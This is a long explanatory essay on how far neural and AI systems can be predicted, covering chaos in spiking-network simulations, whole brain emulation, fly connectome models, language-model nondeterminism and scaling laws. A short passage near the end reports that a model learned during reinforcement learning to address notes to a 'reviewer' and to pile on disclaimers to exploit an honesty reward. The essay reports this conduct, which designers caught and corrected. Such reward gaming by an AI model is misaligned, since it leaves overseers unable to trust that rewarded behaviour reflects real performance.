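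Some networks are less delicate. *Brian2GeNN*, a paper on a tool for moving simulations to graphics processors, reports a test with 16,000 neurons over 10 simulated seconds. When the wiring and starting values were the same, every spike fell in the same time step on ordinary and graphics processors. At lower numerical precision, every neuron still fired the same number of times, and only nine neurons had a spike that shifted by more than one time step.

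### One spike more or less

Rounding errors are unwanted, and better engineering can reduce them. Several researchers have instead changed a simulation on purpose, by the smallest amount that can affect another neuron, to see how the network itself responds.

In October 2005, Izhikevich finished simulating one second of a network of 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, according to *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, a blog post that quotes his website. The simulation took 50 days on 27 processors. Running it again to compare the results would have taken another 50 days.

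He ran that test on a smaller and more detailed model. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) simulated a million neurons with almost half a billion synapses, arranged like the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They ran the network for half an hour of model time with random releases at the synapses, while the connections adjusted to the activity. When they then switched off the randomness, the network stayed active on its own, and nothing in it depended on chance or outside input from that point.

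After another half hour they saved the state and ran it forward twice, once unchanged and once with an extra spike in one neuron. The two traces of overall electrical activity looked alike at first, but on average they were a standard deviation apart after 400 milliseconds, and the change eventually reached every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference. A weaker disturbance, one synaptic input to one cell, often had no effect, and when it did spread, it took longer.

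One spike could do this because the model has nearly 500 synapses per neuron, so an extra spike nudges several hundred cells. Most of them are far from threshold and the nudge leaks away, but a few are close enough to fire a moment early or to fire when they otherwise wouldn't. Each of those spikes then nudges several hundred more cells.

Nolte and colleagues tested this explanation in their model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and 36 million synapses. They fixed the sequence of random numbers, added one spike, and saw the activity diverge. Even a tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually had the same result. They then gave each neuron a recording of the input it had received in an earlier run, so that changes in its own firing could not affect it through other cells. A single extra spike now caused only a small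 disturbance that died away, so the divergence comes from the connections between neurons.

The method had a limitation, because a model synapse that works only some of the time draws a random number whenever a spike reaches it. An extra spike in one run shifts all the later numbers at that synapse, so they no longer match between the two runs. Nolte and colleagues repeated the test with synapses that used no random numbers and found a similar divergence.

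These two models are chaotic, but some other networks amplify only larger disturbances. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) studied networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that recover from a very small disturbance, so two runs that begin almost alike grow more alike. But if one neuron skips one spike, the runs separate exponentially fast. Each course of activity behaves as if it ran inside a tube, where small disturbances fade but a large enough one pushes it onto another course.

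*Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) found that these tubes narrow as a network gains neurons, gains synapses per neuron or fires faster, and widen as the model neurons start their spikes more abruptly. If the spikes start gradually enough, the tubes vanish and any disturbance grows. Whether a rounding error in the last digit makes a run unrepeatable may therefore depend on the network. This might be why some simulations run the same way on a different processor, although nobody seems to have measured the tubes in those networks.

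| Simulation | Neurons | What differed | When the runs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich and Edelman | 1,000,000 | One spike | 0.4 seconds on average |
| Nolte and colleagues | 31,346 | The random numbers | More than halfway to unrelated in 0.02 seconds |
| Turner and Nowotny | 10,000 | Order of addition | About 0.2 seconds |
| Pauli and colleagues | 1,000 | Order of arithmetic | Several hours |
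| Lopes and colleagues | 100 | Order of addition, language or operating system | About 2 seconds |

The times are in simulated seconds or hours. They don't show how a network's size affects the speed of divergence, because the models differ and each team had its own test for when two runs had separated. Izhikevich and Edelman saw faster divergence in larger versions of their model, though they didn't study this in detail. When Nolte and colleagues surrounded their circuit with six copies, making about 220,000 neurons, the speed of divergence hardly changed.

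One of the few practical ways to predict exactly which neurons will fire a minute from now is to run a copy of the simulation in advance, using the saved state, the same random seed and an identical machine. On the 60 processors that Izhikevich and Edelman used, simulating that minute would take an hour. An approximate copy of the state is not good enough, because a single wrong spike in a network of a million neurons makes the forecast unreliable within half a second.

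### What stays the same from seed to seed

The toy neuron fired once every 16 steps for every seed, and many large networks show a similar but less exact regularity in their average firing rate. *Reservoirs of Stability* found that when one neuron skipped a spike, the rest of the network fired a single extra one almost at once, so the overall rate barely changed even though the pattern of spikes diverged from what it would have been.

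Engineers can test a new simulator by comparing its overall activity with that of an established one, without matching every spike. *neuroAIx-Framework*, which describes a machine built to run a standard model of a patch of cortex, compares total spike counts with those from the NEST simulator. The machine produced 222,545,972 spikes and NEST 221,532,831, a difference of 0.46 per cent, whereas two runs on the same system could differ by more than 1 per cent if they were initialised differently. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024), which used reprogrammable chips to run the same kind of model, also found that changing the seed altered the statistics far more than changing the simulator did. When its new simulators used NEST's full precision, they reproduced NEST's spikes exactly.

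Average firing rates can be foreseen for individual neurons as well as for whole populations, if the wiring is the same. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) simulated a fruit fly's brain from its mapped wiring, with random spikes sent into its sugar-sensing neurons. Spike times varied from run to run, even on the same simulator. But when the researchers averaged ten runs on each of two simulators, each neuron's firing rate agreed across the two.

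Rhythms are less dependable. Izhikevich and Edelman's network produced slow waves of 1 to 3 cycles a second and others of about 10, which nobody had programmed into any neuron. A person could reasonably expect them in the next run of that model, but one run is not enough to be sure. Izhikevich's original study of the 1,000-neuron model reported a fast rhythm. When Pauli and colleagues ran their exact copy of that model with 100 seeds, 87 runs settled into a rhythm of about 60 cycles a second and 13 settled at about 40, which the original study had not mentioned.

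They also wrote a cleaner version that kept every idea in the model but used standard arithmetic and drew its own random numbers. Its rates and general activity looked right, but over 100 seeds, 14 runs had the fast rhythm and 86 had the slow one. They did not establish why. A forecast of "about 60 cycles a second" would therefore be right 87 times in 100 for one program and 14 times in 100 for the other, though most readers of the published description would call them the same model.

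Plesser distinguishes networks that fire steadily and irregularly, where a new seed changes only the details, from networks that switch at random between active and quiet periods, where runs can differ much more. Statistics for the second kind should still be consistent, but only over long enough recordings and enough runs.

Some individual spikes are also consistent across seeds. Nolte and colleagues gave their network the same input in every run, recorded from the thalamus of a rat whose whiskers were being moved, but changed all the random numbers inside the network. A small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments each time. Direct input from the thalamus made up no more than 7 per cent of the connections to any layer they examined, and most neurons became much less reliable when the team disabled the network's own response to that input. The connections that amplify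 a stray spike can also carry a strong signal reliably. An observer who knows the incoming signal can therefore predict some spikes without knowing the seed, while that signal dominates.

### Can a network of simple neurons generate random numbers?

If individual spikes are so hard to foresee, a network might serve as a pseudo-random number generator. Mathematicians have studied this for the oldest model, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Each neuron is either on or off, and all of them update together. A neuron is on at the next step if the weights of its connections from neurons that are currently on add up to at least its threshold. The model has no leak and no randomness.

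Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang (2016), in *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions*, proved that a fast test can distinguish a McCulloch-Pitts network from chance if every neuron is visible. The test takes a list of pairs, each consisting of a state of all n neurons and the state one step later. If a McCulloch-Pitts network produced the pairs, the test always accepts the list. If fair coin tosses produced both halves of every pair, and the number of pairs is at least some fixed proportion above 2n, the test rejects the list with a chance of error that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

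The test checks whether any choice of weights and threshold would turn a single neuron on after exactly the states where it was observed to turn on. For example, no neuron can be on after either of two inputs fires alone but off after both or neither fire. Each weight would have to reach the threshold, and the threshold would have to be above zero, so the two weights together would also reach it and the neuron would be on after both fire. Random replies often fit some set of weights when there are few observations, but almost never when there are many. For 100 neurons and 300 random pairs, the chance of a fit is below one in a hundred million.

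In cryptographic terms, these networks cannot provide weak pseudorandom functions, which are secretly chosen functions whose outputs on random inputs no fast observer can distinguish from coin tosses. The theorem applies only to an observer who sees the whole network before and after single steps from unrelated random states. It doesn't establish how well anyone could forecast one long run from a partial view.

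Prediction can become infeasible when most of the neurons are hidden. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that layers of threshold neurons can compute any function of on-off inputs, given a few steps to pass the results along, so they could run a cryptographic pseudorandom generator and show its output on one visible neuron. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most experts assume, an observer who reads only that neuron at the right steps can't tell its output from coin tosses in any reasonable time.

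Much smaller networks can pass weaker tests. Chvátal and colleagues mention a network of 37 neurons in which the output of the first neuron alone passes all ten tests in SmallCrush, a standard test suite for random number generators. Their interest came from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which normally look irregular to neurologists. They leave open whether a McCulloch-Pitts network could look equally irregular to a neurologist, because nobody has yet defined mathematically what a neurologist can detect.

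## Could a simulation foretell what the brain it copies will do?

Someone who has a brain simulation's saved state, its seed and an identical machine can learn what the simulation will do by running a copy first. A living brain has no seed, and nobody can save its state to a file. But if a simulation copied one person's brain accurately enough and ran faster than that brain, it might show what the brain will do before the brain does it.

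In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for scanning a particular brain in fine detail and turning the scan into software that would behave in essentially the same way. They called the result an emulation because it would reproduce both the brain's behaviour and the internal workings that cause it.

### Three aims

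Behaving in essentially the same way could mean several things. Suppose Maria drinks tea on 70 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, and nobody has found a pattern in her choices. A copy of her brain might have any of these aims:

- To behave like some possible person. The copy's choices would look normal for a human being, but not necessarily for Maria.
- To behave like Maria in general. The copy would have her memories and habits, and would choose tea on about 70 per cent of mornings.
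- To match Maria's next act. The copy would choose tea tomorrow if she does, and coffee if she does.

Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success for brain emulation. One requires the full range of human behaviour and learning, and another requires activity more like that of the original brain than of any other. At the limit of a stricter level, if Maria's brain were emulated, people who knew her could not tell whether she or the copy was answering them. The copy could pass that test and still choose coffee on a morning when Maria chose tea. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos to make an emulation behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have behaved with the same noise.

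A copy that behaves like Maria in general can be a poor guide to what she will do tomorrow. If she and the copy each choose tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3, and their randomness is independent, a single run of the copy matches her choice 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Someone who always guesses tea is right 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster would do better to run the copy many times with different seeds and predict the drink it chooses more often. On an ordinary morning, this would only show that Maria usually chooses tea, which her friends already know. The runs would be more useful if she had slept badly and the copy, starting from the same bad night, chose coffee in 90 runs out of 100.

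The copy would need the current state of Maria's brain to start from the same bad night. The roadmap concentrates on methods that slice up a dead brain, so Maria would no longer be alive to choose a drink. These methods would record the brain's structure but miss its ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to lose its memory of the time just before the scan. They don't think this would change who it was, because people have recovered from cold-water accidents that stopped their brain activity for a while.

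Forecasting what a living person will do would require a scan that left her unharmed and captured her brain's activity as well as its wiring. The forecaster would also have to know what she was about to see and hear. And the simulation would have to reach the predicted moment before she did, but Sandberg and Bostrom think that early emulations will probably run more slowly than brains if computing power is scarce.

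### Twelve bounces

Even an excellent scan would contain small errors, which grow rapidly in a chaotic system. In an article for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calculated how rapidly they grow in a simplified game of pinball.

A ball bounces without friction between three round discs of radius R = 2 cm. The discs stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball is launched twice in the same direction, the second time from a point a tiny distance e to one side.

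1. Because the disc is curved, the two paths meet its surface at points that face slightly different ways. The angle between them is at least e/R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so tilting the surface changes the outgoing direction by twice the tilt. After the bounce, the paths separate at an angle of at least 2e/R.
3. The ball travels at least L before it reaches the next disc. By then, the distance between the paths is at least 2eL/R, which is 5e.

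Every bounce therefore makes the error at least five times larger. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one path leads to the middle of a disc, the other misses it.

Better measurement helps very little, because locating the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Quantum mechanics also limits measurement, since fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Good pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps where they can predict its path.

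The limit of about 12 bounces applies to a real ball. A program that simulates the table stores the ball's position as a number, which anyone can copy exactly. A second run with the same starting number and the same arithmetic will follow the same path, however many bounces it runs. Chaos therefore doesn't prevent someone who knows the exact state of a digital run from predicting it. But after about a dozen bounces, the simulated ball and the real one will be in unrelated places, even if the program's laws of motion are exactly right.

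The owners of a simulated brain can also repeat its run as often as they like, but chaos may limit how long the run matches the living brain. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation strictly, as a system whose state and output stay within a fixed tolerance of the original's, and point out that no chaotic system can meet this definition for long. Since a network of only three neurons can be chaotic, they think the brain very probably fails it too. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that nobody could distinguish its run from something the original might have done. A copy could meet this standard and behave like Maria in general without matching her next act.

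### One extra spike in a living brain

In simulations, one extra spike can change which neurons fire across a whole network within half a second. To find out whether living brains are as sensitive, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured the effect of one extra spike in the part of the rat cortex that receives signals from the whiskers (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*).

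Researchers injected single neurons with small pulses of current, each imitating the input from one synapse, and found that about 2 per cent of the pulses caused a spike that would not otherwise have occurred. Since each neuron connects to well over a thousand others, one extra spike should cause about 28 more. In a second experiment, they triggered spikes in one neuron at a time and recorded its neighbours. Over the next 10 to 20 milliseconds, the neighbours' firing rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes a second, close to the 0.04 to 0.08 predicted from the first experiment.

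If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, there would be 784 at the next stage and about 22,000 at the one after. The growth soon levels off, because the network's activity has a limit and the disturbance removes spikes as well as adding them, but by then the pattern of spikes is different from what it would have been without the disturbance. London and colleagues calculated that this process makes each neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to anything the animal senses, which they call "pure noise".

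This makes individual spikes hard to forecast, but not necessarily behaviour. London and colleagues argue that a brain this noisy can't rely much on exact spike times. They think the cortex more likely carries information in firing rates averaged over many neurons, which an extra spike hardly changes. If Maria's choice depends on such averages, a copy could get nearly every spike wrong and still choose the same drink as she does. But if the averages are finely balanced between tea and coffee, one spike might change which drink is chosen.

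The rats were under anaesthetic, which might have affected some of the results. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to make a single neuron in awake mice fire a few extra times. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the other neurons they recorded were firing more, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Earlier estimates, which were for one spike rather than several, had put the share of nearby neurons influenced at fewer than 1 per cent.

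Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to identify which of up to ten neurons they had stimulated, using only the activity of other neurons. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, although London and colleagues had argued that a pattern of activity cannot show which extra spike altered it. The information faded quickly once the stimulation stopped. An extra spike may therefore leave a recognisable trace for a fraction of a second before it becomes part of the noise.

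Neurons can also fire very regularly when something drives them strongly. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in millisecond-scale periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would with random firing, and often as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron that averages 0.7 spikes per touch must vary a little, since it can't fire seven-tenths of a spike, but its variance can be as low as 0.21, compared with 0.7 for random firing. A forecaster who knew exactly when a whisker would touch something could predict these neurons' firing well without a copy of the whole brain.

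### How long would the match last?

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review of the experimental evidence, concludes that both chaotic and regular behaviour can occur at every scale from single cells to whole societies. The same tissue can switch between them. When researchers flashed a light fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responded the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeated only every second flash. Above 12, it repeated every fourth flash, and above 15 it became chaotic.

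Scalp recordings, which average the activity of millions of neurons, have not settled whether a whole brain is normally chaotic, because chaos that involves many variables is hard to distinguish from noise. The evidence is clearer for epileptic seizures, during which the activity is chaotic and an error doubles in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows will stop matching it within about a second. The argument relies on how long an error takes to grow by a fixed factor, but the length of a forecast also depends on the error's initial size. If an error starts at a millionth of the full range and doubles every half second, it takes 20 doublings, or about ten seconds, to spoil the forecast. Similarly, a pinball forecast lasts for 12 bounces even though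 the error grows fivefold at each one.

A second may still be about the practical limit for predicting individual spikes, because any realistic copy would start with at least one spike out of place. The limit for predicting a person's actions could be different, and nobody has measured it.

AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic or because their averages are stable. Weather forecasters likewise know that July will be warmer than January, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Historical averages give better long-range forecasts than a detailed model of the atmosphere, and knowing someone's habits might similarly predict their behaviour better than simulating every neuron.

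However, a single different choice can also make a copy's average behaviour differ from the original's. If Maria happens to choose coffee on a morning when the milk is sour, she may give up coffee for good. A copy that chose tea that day would go on drinking coffee on 30 per cent of mornings.

### Is simulated noise good enough?

Some events in the brain involve so few molecules that chance can decide whether a gene switches on. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to simulate this chance with pseudo-random numbers from a generator that takes a very long time to repeat. They expect problems only if the brain's noise contains "hidden variables", meaning that it looks random but carries information the brain uses. They have seen no evidence of this, and they add that anyone who distrusts pseudo-random numbers could attach a device that generates truly random numbers from quantum events.

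Given what we know about good generators, replacing truly random numbers with pseudo-random ones shouldn't noticeably change how often the copy chooses tea, just as it shouldn't change how often Dennett's chess program wins. But we can't use either kind of number to predict the noise in Maria's own brain tomorrow, so neither helps the copy match her next act.

The philosopher Corry Shores has two objections. The first, from *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores 2011), is that the brain's noise may be "wild", a term he takes from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. Wild noise includes extreme events far more often than a bell curve would allow, and each event can affect others long afterwards. Shores doubts that a computer could easily imitate this.

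Wild noise is less of an obstacle because a program can produce its lasting effects with ordinary pseudo-random numbers. For example, it can keep a list of ten numbers and output their sum at each step, replacing the first number every step, the second every two steps, the third every four, and so on. Because some numbers are rarely replaced, each sum depends partly on numbers drawn long before. A program can also draw its numbers from a distribution in which extreme values are common. Researchers would have to measure the pattern of the brain's noise to imitate it properly, but they wouldn't need a special source of randomness to reproduce it.

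Shores's other objection would apply even if the noise were perfect. He imagines copying a slot machine. If the copy always gives the same results as the original, we can use it to predict the original, which is then no longer unpredictable. If the copy gives its own results, it preserves the element of chance, but its results will differ from the original's. Shores thinks a copied brain would behave like the second kind of copy and could drift far from the original, so an attempt to copy a person might produce "an entirely different person altogether".

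One reply is that noise also separates people from their own recent selves. Maria's brain has been noisy all week, and with different noise she would have had some different thoughts and perhaps made different choices, but she is still Maria. If a week of noise makes the copy somebody else, it should make her somebody else too.

Shores could answer that Maria has only one past self, whereas she and the copy exist at the same time and can't both be the same person. That is a serious problem, but noise doesn't cause it. Even without noise, two copies would diverge if one lived in Lisbon and the other in Leeds.

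Reproducing how something generally behaves is a different aim from matching what it does next. For example, a casino that replaces a worn-out slot machine wants the new one to have the same odds. A machine that gave the same results as another at the same moment would be useful only to a cheat. Shores shows that a noisy copy of Maria can't be relied on to match her next act, but doesn't show that the copy fails to behave like her in general.

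### Penrose on understanding

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that a computer can imitate chance and chaos. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he observed that a weather program can produce typical weather even if it doesn't predict the actual weather. Likewise, a computer could reproduce the typical behaviour of a brain whose only special features were noise and chaos. But he thinks that brains can also understand, which no computer can do.

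His argument builds on Turing's proof that no halting checker can exist.

1. Suppose a procedure A captured every method that mathematicians have for establishing that a program never stops, and suppose A was never wrong.
2. Turing's construction can then produce a particular program that never stops, although A cannot establish this.
3. Mathematicians who knew that A was never wrong could follow the construction and see that the program never stops.
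4. They would then know something that A could not establish, although A was supposed to capture all their methods. So no such procedure exists.

The third step is the weak point. If A described everything relevant in a mathematician's brain, it would be far too large for anyone to check, and it would probably make mistakes, as mathematicians do. People who don't know that A is never wrong can conclude only that if A is reliable, the program never stops, and A could derive that too. The argument does show that if mathematicians were such a procedure, they could not know for certain that it was free of error.

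If Penrose were right, a simulated brain might not behave like any possible person, because it could not do mathematics as people do. He looks for the missing ingredient in an undiscovered theory that would unite quantum mechanics and gravity. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that there is no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry. According to one calculation they cite, the quantum states that such a process needs would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in a neuron, roughly ten billion times too short to affect its firing. Supporters of quantum theories of mind answer that something in the cell may protect these states. If so, copying a brain might require a quantum computer. But if the brain has Penrose's missing ingredient, even an ordinary quantum computer would not be enough, because it can compute only what a classical computer could compute with enough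 time.

### Aaronson on facts nobody can know

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson asked whether brains might depend not only on ordinary quantum chance but also on facts that nobody can assign odds to. Physicists can calculate the odds of random quantum events such as radioactive decay, so if brains depended only on chance of this kind, a copy could still reproduce the odds that Maria chooses tea.

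He suggested that some particles may carry quantum states that nothing has disturbed since the early universe. Under quantum mechanics, no one can copy an unknown state, and measuring it fully would disturb it. The known laws of physics also don't give probabilities for these initial states. If the brain amplified a few of them enough to affect its firing, forecasters would have no sound basis for assigning any probability, such as 0.7, to Maria choosing tea. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds.

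Aaronson offered the idea as a speculation that evidence could refute. Scientists could refute it by finding that the brain has a clean dividing line between what affects behaviour and the molecular details beneath it. A digital computer has a similar line, because small variations in electric current don't matter as long as each bit remains a 0 or a 1. If the brain had one too, scientists could copy everything relevant to behaviour without knowing the state of every molecule. A machine that scanned living people without harming them and then gave reliable odds for their choices would also count against the idea.

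Sandberg and Bostrom assume that such a dividing line exists and call it scale separation. Most participants in their workshop guessed that it lies between a model of spiking neurons and one that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that if no line exists, whole brain emulation is impossible. Finding such a line would support their project and refute Aaronson's suggestion.

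Nobody has yet shown that events at the scale of molecules can change a brain's decisions. Experiments show that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, but a neuron is far larger than a molecule. AI Impacts thinks chaos could sometimes amplify molecular events enough to affect decisions, though it knows of no evidence that the human brain magnifies quantum effects, as birds' eyes seem to do when they sense magnetic fields. Even that evidence would not be enough for Aaronson, because the magnified events might still be random in the ordinary way, with probabilities that can be calculated.

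### What a simulated fly can predict

The best test so far of a brain simulation's predictions comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, based on the mapped wiring of one adult female. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and gave them all the same properties.

The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which others responded, including those that make the fly extend its feeding tube. They also used the model to predict the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons, then tested some of these predictions in living flies, using light to control the cells. About nine in ten of the predictions they tested were correct. This is impressive for a model that treats all neurons alike, and suggests that wiring alone determines a good deal of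 simple behaviour.

Shiu and colleagues predicted how fruit flies in general respond to a signal. They built their model from the wiring of one dead fly and tested its predictions on other flies of the same species. The model therefore did well at something like behaving as a possible fly would, but they did not test whether it could predict what one particular fly would do next.

In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body and showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Some admirers called this an uploaded fly. Critics pointed out that separate control programs turned a few signals from the brain model into leg movements, so the lifelike walk was weak evidence about the brain model. A fairer test would be to change something in the simulated brain and check whether the virtual fly's behaviour changes as a real fly's would. In a 2025 review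 of the field, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, call for standard tests of this sort, which combine behaviour in a body with responses to deliberate interference.

Their review describes progress. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote that nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the worm *C. elegans*, although biologists had known the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986. By 2025, models based on the worm's wiring could reproduce some of its behaviours in a simulated body. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Computers have run simplified networks nearly the size of the human brain.

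Brain simulations mainly lack data about what real neurons do. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how chemicals such as hormones alter its activity. Most models leave these chemicals out. Recording neurons' activity could supply some of the missing data, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Without such a recording, nobody can set a simulated brain to the same starting state as a living one.

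Records of behaviour can't fill the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. The diary contains much less information than the writer's brain. Such a model might correctly predict Maria's morning drink, if she wrote about it often enough, without having any information about the reasons for her choice.

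Scientists also have to kill an animal to map its wiring at the level of synapses, so by the time they could build a copy of its brain, the animal would have no future behavior to predict. They could still test the copy against the animal's past brain activity. They would record the brain for as long as possible, set aside the last few minutes of the recording, map the brain after death, and see how much of the set-aside activity the simulation reproduced. So far, scientists have both recorded the activity and mapped the wiring of very few animals' brains.

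## How much do the designers of trained AI systems foresee?

Engineers can read every connection strength in a trained AI system, save its exact state and run it again. No one can yet do any of this with a living brain. Even so, engineers can't foresee everything the system will do. How well they can predict it depends on whether they are forecasting its exact output, its average performance or its rare behaviour.

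### What the designers write

In an ordinary program, the programmer writes the rules that produce the behaviour. The designers of a trained system write a learning procedure and choose the data, and the procedure finds the rules. Suppose a tiny system has one adjustable number, w, and answers any input x with w × x. Its designers start w at 0, give it the input 2 with the correct answer 6, and repeat this correction:

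new w = w + 0.1 × (6 − 2w) × 2.

The first correction raises w to 1.2, the next two raise it to 1.92 and 2.352, and it then gradually approaches 3. Nobody typed a 3 into the program, and if the correct answer had been 8, the same code would have brought w towards 4.

The final value of this w is easy to foresee because one number has to fit one example. A large language model, which continues a text one piece at a time, has billions of such numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them to fit an enormous amount of text. The code, the data, the seed and the order of the arithmetic determine the final weights, but the only known way to find them is to do the training. Anthropic can read every weight in its own models, yet its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its researchers publish work on the insides of models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Turing expected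 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it.

Training can also produce habits that nobody intended. After learning from text, most models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February a model called Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because some other tasks had included one. It also piled on disclaimers, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. The designers had chosen every reward, but they discovered these habits by watching the model. The company then discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

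### One prompt, eighty answers

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" it gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1. The program draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. It writes "mat" if the number is below 0.6, "floor" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "roof" otherwise. It then repeats the process with the longer text. If the pseudo-random number generator starts from the same seed and the probabilities are the same, the program writes the same text every time.

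A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 would change the three probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the program takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

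Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where they are set to always pick the most probable next token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Someone who had seen one answer could therefore have predicted the first 102 tokens of the next, and almost certainly the 103rd, but would have had little chance of predicting the whole text.

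Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the most probable token, because the server handles the prompt in a batch with other people's requests. The size of the batch affects how the processor divides up its long sums. This changes the rounding, which can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and every later token then follows from a different text. Engineers had often blamed graphics processors for adding numbers in a varying order, which does make some brain simulations unrepeatable. But the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text give identical results when repeated on identical data.

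The server is still deterministic if we count everybody's requests as inputs, but each user sees only their own request and can't predict the others. The lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method.

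*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also significantly change a model's responses. The effect is greatest in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows and how often the final answer is right.

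With the fix, a developer can learn an exact answer in advance by running the same model on the same prompt. This requires the full computation, and it works only for prompts the developer already has.

### Predicting averages from smaller runs

Developers can predict a model's average error much better than its exact words. The usual measure of this error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a loss of about 2.08.

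Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power, data and weights, in a pattern called a scaling law. Suppose three training runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first drop is 0.20 and the second is 0.16, or four-fifths as large. If the drops keep shrinking by that ratio, the loss will be about 2.21 at 1,000 units and 2.11 at 10,000. This shortcut lets the developers use 111 units to forecast the result of a run that needs 10,000. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing, and nobody has proved that it must.

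OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used thousands of times less computing power. It was less successful at predicting particular abilities. Its forecasts for a set of programming problems were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Larger models had been doing worse on another test, which asked whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Loss averages a model's prediction error over all kinds of text, so designers can forecast it accurately without knowing which tasks the model will be able to do.

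Forecasts of general ability are less direct, because they usually extend a trend across models that different companies built in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, the group reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, so one release raised the record by as much as the trend would in about four months.

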